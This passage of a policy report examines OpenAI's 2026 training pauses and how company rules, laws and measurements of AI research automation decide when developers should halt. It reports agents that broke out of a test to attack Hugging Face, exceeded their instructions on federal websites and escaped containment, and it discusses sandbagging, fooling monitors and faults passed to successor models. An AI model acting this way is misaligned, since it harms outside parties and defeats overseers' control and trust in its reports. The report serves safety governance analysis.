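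Business Today also describes a test in which OpenAI replayed the July attack with its newer monitoring in place. The monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve the monitoring, so the test doesn't show how well it would catch a new kind of attack.

### What OpenAI paused, and why

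OpenAI restricted its own use of models before it paused any training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, disclosed that staff had met new kinds of failure while using a long-running model internally. Its pre-release tests had missed these failures, so OpenAI paused access to the model. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

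On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It therefore paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it was keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. The company used the time to secure its research systems, have testers attack them, and extend its monitoring. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

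It's hard to say which of the two reasons mattered more. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that OpenAI's safety policy already committed it to pausing development at the critical level, and that it had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI might have slowed down because of Astra even without the attack. If so, a threshold for a capability normally feared because of misuse led OpenAI to pause training before the model had any customers.

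Anthropic initially saw no need to follow, saying its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some training.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. It covered training, evaluation and any tool use by the company's most capable models, and OpenAI said it would last until the company had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had tested its systems further. OpenAI also abandoned the model that had escaped, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).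 But in its own report, OpenAI gives the escape of 20 September as the reason for the pause (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause that OpenAI counted as 11 days. That count seems to start on 20 September, when staff stopped the escaped agent's run, although the company did not announce the wider pause until 25 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access.

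OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it wanted more time to meet its safety criteria, and on 17 November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI held back the earlier model because of how it behaved, with no suggestion that customers would misuse it. Withholding a model protects customers, but according to Exame, Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove its risks.

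### Whether to sort by capability or by route

Since July, it has been hard to treat cyberattacks and biological weapons as dangerous only through misuse, and automated research as dangerous only in the developer's laboratory. A ban on releasing OpenAI's internal model would have changed nothing, because the company did not plan to release it. The table compares the Hugging Face attack with four invented cases.

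| Case | Who does the harm | Must customers have the model? | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a released model to attack a hospital | A customer | Yes | Refusals, classifiers, vetting, closing the account |
| A spy steals a model and uses it to attack a power company | A thief | No | Better security, or not training the model |
| An employee uses an unreleased model to write malware | An insider | No | Limits on staff access, records of what staff do |
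| Agents leave their test and attack Hugging Face | The agents | No | Isolation, monitoring, stopping the test |
| Agents introduce a fault into the next model's training | The agents | No | Monitoring, limits on internal use, a training halt |

The hospital, power company, malware and Hugging Face cases all depend on cyber capability, but each needs different measures. A policy that treats cyber capability as a misuse problem will cover the hospital case and probably miss the other three. How the capability leads to harm is therefore a better guide to what a developer should stop than the capability itself.

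They are less useful for deciding when it should stop. An auditor can test whether a model can break into a network, but not whether somebody will later steal the model. A trigger probably still has to be based on a capability, because that is what people can measure in advance. The plan should set out a response for each way that capability could do harm. OpenAI did something like this with Astra, restricting both what customers could do and the conditions in which it trained the model.

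Biological weapons still fit the misuse route fairly well, because an escaped agent with a deep knowledge of viruses would need somebody to do the laboratory work. That may change, since agents might recruit people by persuasion or coercion, as METR has suggested, and robotic laboratories would leave less for a person to do. For now, though, biology differs from hacking more clearly in its need for people to do physical work than in how dangerous it is.

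The events of 2026 can also be read as security failures, which call for better security rather than a halt. This reading has strong support, since OpenAI's usual safeguards greatly reduced the dangerous behaviour and it resumed training after making repairs. However, its August work did not prevent the September escape, and its own agents found more flaws after that. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had also found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed this, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repair.

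A company in this position may have to stop training from time to time, because more capable models will find weaknesses that earlier ones missed. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. Its past pauses lasted days or weeks, and the company alone decided when each began, what it covered and when it ended. They are good evidence that a frontier developer can survive a short pause in training, but much weaker evidence that the whole industry could sustain a long one.

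In 2026, hacking agents did harm from inside a developer, so such harm is no longer unique to automated research. The stronger distinction is that automated research produces the next model. When OpenAI stopped its agents in July, the attack ended, and investigators could begin to list and repair the damage. If the agents had spent that week working on a successor's training instead, OpenAI would still have had the successor after switching them off, along with any fault they had put into it.

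## What company policies and laws restrict at each threshold

Preventing a model from passing a fault to its successor requires restricting training or internal use. Most rules that could do this come from the companies themselves. By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Typically, the company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises precautions if a model has it. Nine of the policies included conditions for holding back a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

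Legislators have mostly built on these policies. The EU's AI Act, together with a voluntary code of practice, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) leave large developers to define their own thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The table lists the main thresholds in shortened wording.

| Rule | Threshold | What it restricts | Must the developer stop? |
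|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Release, plus security during development | No, but release waits for safeguards |
| OpenAI, High, self-improvement | The model helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assigned to every researcher | Release, plus security during development | No, but release waits for safeguards |
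| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without people | Development and release | Yes, until safeguards are adequate |
| OpenAI, Critical, self-improvement | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Development and release | Yes, until safeguards are adequate |
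| Anthropic, AI research | AI progress runs about twice as fast | No fixed activity; Anthropic publishes its view of the risk | Not since February 2026, unless Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | AI progress speeds up substantially, or AI can replace a whole research team | Security, release and large-scale internal use | Possibly, if safeguards are not ready |
| Meta, critical risk | The model uniquely enables a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | Development | Yes, if Meta can't reduce the risk |
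| EU AI Act and code | Risk tiers that each developer defines | Release, and under the code also development and use | Under the code, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Thresholds that each developer defines | Nothing directly; developers must publish and follow a policy | No |

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have them during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

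The High level's requirements address misuse much better than self-improvement, because safeguards at release don't stop a model from speeding up OpenAI's own researchers. The requirements also include security during development, which makes the model harder to steal but doesn't slow the research.

At the Critical threshold for automated research, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. It also requires safeguards during development for Critical biological or cyber capabilities. OpenAI treats automated research as a separate danger but responds to it much as it does to the worst forms of misuse.

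In practice the stop can be short and partial, as it was with Astra. OpenAI paused only the work that didn't meet its stricter security rules, and it began releasing the model two days after announcing in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI itself judged that its safeguards were good enough. Under the framework, a group of its own safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

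These thresholds may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the company's systems. The new version is meant to connect the safeguards for training and release, according to *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026). By the end of November, there was no clear sign of the new version. OpenAI had published new procedures but no capability thresholds to replace those of April 2025, which therefore still seem to apply.

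### Whether the self-improvement threshold comes too late

Critics have attacked OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement in particular. OpenAI can meet it by either building a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or producing a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would have to take four weeks.

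*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that far too much could happen in those months. If "several" means six, a company working at five times the old pace would make 30 months of progress before the threshold took effect, which the post rounds up to about three years. In OpenAI's own example, six new generations could arrive in that time, each able to help build the next. If "several" means three, the total is still 15 months. Neither figure includes the progress made while research was speeding up to that pace.

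The criticism is sound on this point, even though a superhuman research agent would trigger OpenAI's halt immediately, without those months having to pass. By then the company would already have a system that could do the research better than the people supervising it. OpenAI could also stop earlier voluntarily, as it did twice in 2026, but a threshold is supposed to determine when the company must stop even if it would rather continue.

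According to the post, Anthropic used a threshold of twice the old pace instead of five times. The doubling that METR estimated for Anthropic would put a company close to the lower threshold and far from the higher one. This comparison is rough because METR did not measure from the same starting point as either company's policy.

The second complaint is that OpenAI can relax its rules if a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards. OpenAI does allow itself this, but on conditions:

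- It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, and announce publicly that it is adjusting its requirements.
- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The post mentions these conditions in a footnote but still calls the provision an escape hatch. That seems a little harsh, since OpenAI could not use it quietly or just copy a careless rival, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions.

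The exception also makes more sense for misuse than for automated research. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI's restrictions protect the public less. But a rival's reckless use of AI in research doesn't make OpenAI's own research safer, and it may add to the danger because two companies could then lose control of their systems instead of one. The exception applies when a rival releases a system, so a rival that kept its research model private would not obviously trigger it.

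### Anthropic's dropped pledge and Google DeepMind's research levels

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched each dangerous capability with the safeguards it would require, and committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put them in place. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

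The change is consistent with Anthropic's June argument against pausing alone. It also means one of the companies most worried about automated research has no fixed level of automation at which it must stop. Anthropic voluntarily adopted the training delay and the 14-day wait in November.

Automated research might itself give a company a large lead. Under a condition based on having a lead, Anthropic would then have more reason to pause just as its research was becoming most dangerous, which is probably how the condition should work. But if several companies automated their research at about the same time, none would have a lead, and the condition would not apply to Anthropic even though the total danger was greater.

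Google DeepMind separates automated research from misuse more clearly. According to METR, the company's Frontier Safety Framework has three sets of thresholds, for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. The research set has two levels. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

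In version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach these research levels. It had previously concentrated on reviews before external release. The change is one of the few cases where a company responds differently to automated research because the harm can happen inside the company. Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro placed that model below the research levels, but the company has since announced more capable models.

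### OpenAI's rules for each stage

OpenAI's newest rules apply whether or not a model has reached a capability threshold. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, says structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a full safety case, but acknowledges how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

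Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new security flaw undermines the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run at once.

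OpenAI holds the leader responsible for a run accountable for its safety case and any incidents, including in performance reviews, which gives the leader a personal reason to be careful. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, but the company's oversight bodies can see the safety case, and auditors must have enough access to check it.

A run can also stop without a decision by senior leaders, because training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Help Net Security reports that under a related rule from August, staff should pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The rule covers training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

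The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and left out internal use and release. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI had gone further, requiring an approved safety case for every research job in which agents use a model, including tests and data processing.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, set out rules for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model to behave as intended.

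A model can affect far more once it is deployed internally. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that it can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model tries to bypass security limits and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the model would act. The versions employees use have the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse as the public versions, and OpenAI monitors all internal use of frontier models.

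These rules address much of what a ban on release would miss. A misaligned model might fail the review and never get access to the code that produces its successor. The reviews do less to address the speed of research. A well-behaved model could pass every review and still make OpenAI's research three times as fast, which would leave people less time to understand the results. The stage rules don't require OpenAI to slow down in that case, and the model would still be some way below the Critical threshold for self-improvement.

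### How far the laws reach inside a company

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those from development. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear what the law requires of a company that uses a model only for its own research.

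The code of practice goes further for the companies that sign it. They must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, according to the text METR quotes. Measure 4.2 lets them continue development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a training halt, but signing is voluntary and developers judge their own risks.

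The European Commission can fine a developer, require it to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model from the market under Article 93. None of these powers expressly allows it to stop training. The Commission might try to stop training by requiring risk reduction, but a company could reply that the law doesn't cover a model still in development.

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little for a frontier company, and no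 state authority can order training to stop.

A company can also violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own published framework. A promise to halt could therefore become legally binding, which gives companies a reason to be cautious about what they promise. OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers released models and, in some cases, internal ones, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law, so the promise to halt at Critical may be harder to enforce than it looks.

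New York's RAISE Act will require developers to disclose a serious safety incident within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. An earlier version would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law largely follows California's in relying on published policies and reports, and it does not create a power to halt training.

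Internal use is hard to regulate even where a law covers it. Kwon and Casper point out that companies change their internal systems continuously, while many legal checks happen at fixed times. A quarterly summary may describe a research system that the company has since replaced.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also describes risks as now emerging during development itself. AISI, a government body that tests frontier models, wants to help the industry agree on better practices, which might later inform formal standards, but it is not trying to impose requirements.

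### The White House Accord and outside assessors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so the government can't use it to stop a training run.

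On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. Their first assessments will focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

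For Apollo's part of the work, six people will spend four months within OpenAI examining whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether models have tried this during internal use, and whether monitors would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also found that outside groups had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber capabilities, but that none had tested it for self-improvement. Apollo will now partly address this complaint by studying some of the dangers of automated research, but OpenAI, not Apollo, still decides whether the company has reached the self-improvement threshold.

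### Whether the rules single out automated research

Six of the twelve company policies in METR's comparison list automated AI research or self-improvement as a separate danger, while eleven list chemical or biological weapons. The policies of Meta and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, cover only cyber and biological or chemical dangers, yet both include conditions for halting development. These companies evidently think misuse alone can justify stopping work on a model.

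The rules therefore give only limited support to the idea that automated research is a stronger reason than misuse to halt training. Companies tend to reserve a halt for the most severe level of any type of danger, and for cases where their safeguards are inadequate. Google DeepMind does treat the two risks differently in its reviews of internal use, but those reviews restrict how the company uses a model and don't by themselves stop it from training another.

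California's SB 53 treats internal use of a model as a separate source of danger, but the danger it describes is a model escaping oversight. A company whose research had become five times faster under apparently good supervision would not violate the law for that reason. Of the rules compared here, only the companies' own thresholds refer to the pace of research, and Anthropic's no longer comes with a firm promise to stop.

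The companies may eventually agree on common rules. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (1 December 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet proposed a number for the first limit or explained how a developer would pass the check.

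## How each kind of threshold can be measured and checked

A threshold can stop a developer only if somebody can tell when the developer has reached it. A misuse threshold depends mostly on what the model can do, so an outside tester with access can check it by asking the model to plan work with a dangerous virus or break into a practice network. The result should be much the same whichever company owns the model.

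How far AI automates research also depends on the organisation using it. Suppose two companies have the same model. One runs 30,000 copies on its own experiments day and night, while the other lets its engineers use a few to fix bugs. A test of the model gives the same result at both companies, but only the first has automated much of its research. To tell the companies apart, a tester needs to know how much of the research AI does, how much computing power it uses and how much faster results come. Most of that information is in records that only the company can see.

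### What misuse tests can miss

The public version of a model refuses dangerous requests, so testing it partly measures the refusals. Testers therefore need a helpful-only version, which usually requires the developer's cooperation. Anthropic used such a version of Claude Mythos Preview in a trial on planning laboratory work with viruses, according to Delaney and colleagues. The trial compared people who had this version with people who had an older model or no AI.

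Even a careful trial of this kind ends with a written plan. Nobody would let the volunteers make a dangerous virus to see whether the plan works, so the testers must estimate how many of them would fail in the laboratory. With hacking, testers can run the whole attack on a practice network, but models become too capable for the tests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of all of Anthropic's cyber tests. After that, the tests could no longer show how much better a later model was.

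A model's failure on a test is also weaker evidence than a success. Breaking into the network shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts. It might also have recognised the test and done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In either case, the developer could wrongly conclude that a dangerous model was below the threshold.

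Models may also recognise tests of research ability, but the company can compare the results with the real research its model does every day. If a model failed the tests and then did excellent work, the company would probably notice. No company has a similar record of its model's everyday work on viruses.

### Tests on research tasks

The simplest way to measure research automation is to give a model research tasks and score the results. In CORE-Bench, for example, the model is given the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the findings. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

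Such scores are easy to produce, but most of the tests cover software engineering. Chan and colleagues add that real research has vaguer aims than the test tasks, takes longer and depends on other projects. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. A rising score therefore shows that automated research is getting closer, but doesn't measure how close it is.

An independent test in July 2026 came closer to real research. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents are unlikely to have seen the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

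The result comes from only two case studies, and both developers have since released stronger models. It is still informative because the agents could do the engineering but fell short on the science. The researchers' post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, calls this shortfall an unresolved bottleneck but leaves open whether it is an obstacle to recursive self-improvement. A company might improve its models through thousands of small engineering gains without its agents ever producing a paper that a good researcher would accept.

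### The share of work that AI does

The share of code that AI writes, now above 90% at Anthropic, is easy to measure but can be misleading. A routine test counts as much as a new training method of the same length, and AI writes a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company's code output had risen eightfold, a figure Anthropic called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

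Anthropic built its R&D Automation Index to cover the rest of the research as well. It borrowed the scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to watching over training runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rates each task from 0 to 5:

- At level 0 or 1, AI does nothing or is occasionally convenient.
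- At level 2, AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything.
- At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close direction.
- At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.
- At level 5, AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

Anthropic rated its own work from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, which is the share rated level 4. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% was at level 3 or above and that none had reached level 5.

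At least 64% of the work was therefore at level 3. Level 3 differs from level 4 in whether a person directed Claude closely or only supervised it, and people could reasonably disagree about that. Slightly more generous ratings could raise the 26% substantially even if Claude did exactly the same work. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to assess AI-generated work.

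The rise from under 1% in February is probably too large to come from the ratings alone. But if a halt were set at 50% on this index, for example, people would argue over individual ratings, which the company itself would assign. Epoch AI also admits that a list of human tasks could fail to measure automation if AI systems found ways of doing research that differ from how people do it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, instead announced a milestone, saying that the company now had an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including ones that would take a skilled person a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, and by November the ratio had reached 5.7. eWeek's *OpenAI's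 AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

More than half of the successful tasks OpenAI's intern did that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases, so the success rates are approximate. High-level planning still made up very little of its agents' output.

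### Why a high share need not mean high speed

If Claude instantly finished the 26% of the work that it leads, and the rest took as long as before, the research would take 74% of its former time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because the work it leads still takes time.

Anthropic's own reports show a gap between how much code AI writes and how much it speeds up research. In August, the company wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of its merged code, but it did not believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). One reason is that people still had to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this review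 as the company's new bottleneck.

The pace of research also depends on computing power. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* defines a fivefold acceleration of research labour as a gain worth as much to a company as having its employees work five times faster. According to the paper, the research itself won't necessarily go five times faster. A researcher with five times as many ideas must still wait for chips to test them. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but the company also had many more chips, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents.

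Progress can also speed up a lot while people still do much of the work. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. An agent could find a single training improvement worth more than a year of routine code. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research but much less understanding of how far this will accelerate AI capabilities. A trigger based only on the share of work done by AI could therefore go off too early or too late.

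### Surveys, trials and software progress

The easiest way to estimate speed is to ask the staff. When Anthropic surveyed 130 of its staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI made them four times as productive. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought this was too high. METR had similar doubts about the survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them. Its own earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

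People may overrate a tool because it is new. As Chan and colleagues point out, they may also forget the time it saves them on a task they no longer think of as part of their job. A survey is probably more useful for comparing teams than for measuring how much a tool helps. If capabilities staff report much larger gains than safety staff, the difference is important evidence even if both groups exaggerate.

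In a controlled trial, researchers give comparable tasks to people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. If people with AI do best, people still contribute something. Such trials need many skilled and expensive participants, and the result depends on which tasks the researchers choose. They also can't easily reproduce a whole company, where code that one person writes faster may wait longer for review.

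The rate of software progress is a more direct measure of whether a speed threshold has been crossed. Chan and colleagues propose measuring how much less computing power a developer needs each year to reach the same score on a test. If it needed 1,000 chips for a month last year and 500 for a month this year, its efficiency has doubled. A large and lasting rise in the rate of these efficiency gains would suggest that research had accelerated, whatever share of the work AI was doing.

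This is harder to measure than it sounds, because a company can reduce the computing power needed for old results without improving its best ones, and the size of a gain may depend on the size of the experiment. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small experiments and 26 times as efficient in experiments that used thirty times as much computing power. Two honest companies could therefore report very different rates for the same improvement.

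The rate also doesn't show what caused the improvement, which could be better data or larger experiments rather than AI doing the research. The cause may not matter much for a threshold meant to give governments time to prepare, since they would have less time either way. It matters more if the worry is that people are losing track of the research. To measure that, Chan and colleagues suggest recording how much time researchers spend reviewing AI's work, how many defects they miss, and which actions agents may take without approval.

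### What developers could disclose

Outsiders currently depend on voluntary releases of information from companies, which Toner and colleagues call patchy. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a standard set of disclosures. It would apply to any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as research, testing or producing training data, even if customers can use the same model. The main items are:

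- **Capabilities.** How internal models relate to public ones, how they score on research tests, and how much of the company's internal computing power they use.
- **Use.** Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards.** How the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested how easily they could fool the monitors.
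- **Governance.** Which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it will do if a model behaves badly.

The proportion of training changes that an expert reviews may be the most useful of these for a trigger, because it concerns the step at which one model influences the next. It would need a definition of "review", since a company could otherwise count a quick glance as one. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing new test scores after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that is sooner.

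Companies have good reasons to be careful about what they publish. A competitor could learn about a training run months before release, or see that the company had moved most of its chips to internal research and feel it must do the same. A misaligned model could use a detailed account of the safeguards to evade them. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose keeping public reports brief and giving the details to regulators or trusted auditors.

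Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, including AI's part in major decisions and its attempts to sabotage research. Publishing only industry totals would protect each company's secrets. But a total could easily hide one company that had moved far ahead of the others, and a trigger must identify that company.

The law already requires some of this information. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models, as Delaney and colleagues explain, but the code doesn't specify which measures they should report. Delaney and colleagues also expect that companies may become reluctant to release the models that help their research most, because competitors would benefit from them too. If so, outsiders will learn less from testing public models, and internal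 reports will matter more.

### What evaluators inside a company can see

Somebody still has to check that the reports are true. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access to its processes, systems and data comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could rate a sample of the work behind the 26% figure themselves, test unreleased models, and see how the company divides its chips between projects. They could also ask researchers whether they really read what they approve.

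This kind of access also helps evaluators test safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. No outsider could have found these by testing a public model.

METR's review of Anthropic's research gives a rough idea of what embedded evaluators could achieve, although ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's McCandlish describes the two as separate. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's report, lists what METR's staff saw between 12 August and 29 October. They had data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and they interviewed Anthropic's researchers.

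Even with all this, the evaluators could say only that capabilities were advancing at between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier pace, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes. That range extends well below and well above a threshold of twice the earlier pace, so they couldn't tell whether Anthropic had crossed it. Much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. Better access lets evaluators see what the company keeps secret, but they still can't observe how fast the research would have gone without AI.

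Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public learned less than the evaluators did. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. If a halt depended on such a judgement, the evaluator would need protection from the company, which could presumably end the evaluator's access if it disliked the conclusion.

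### What a foreign state can see

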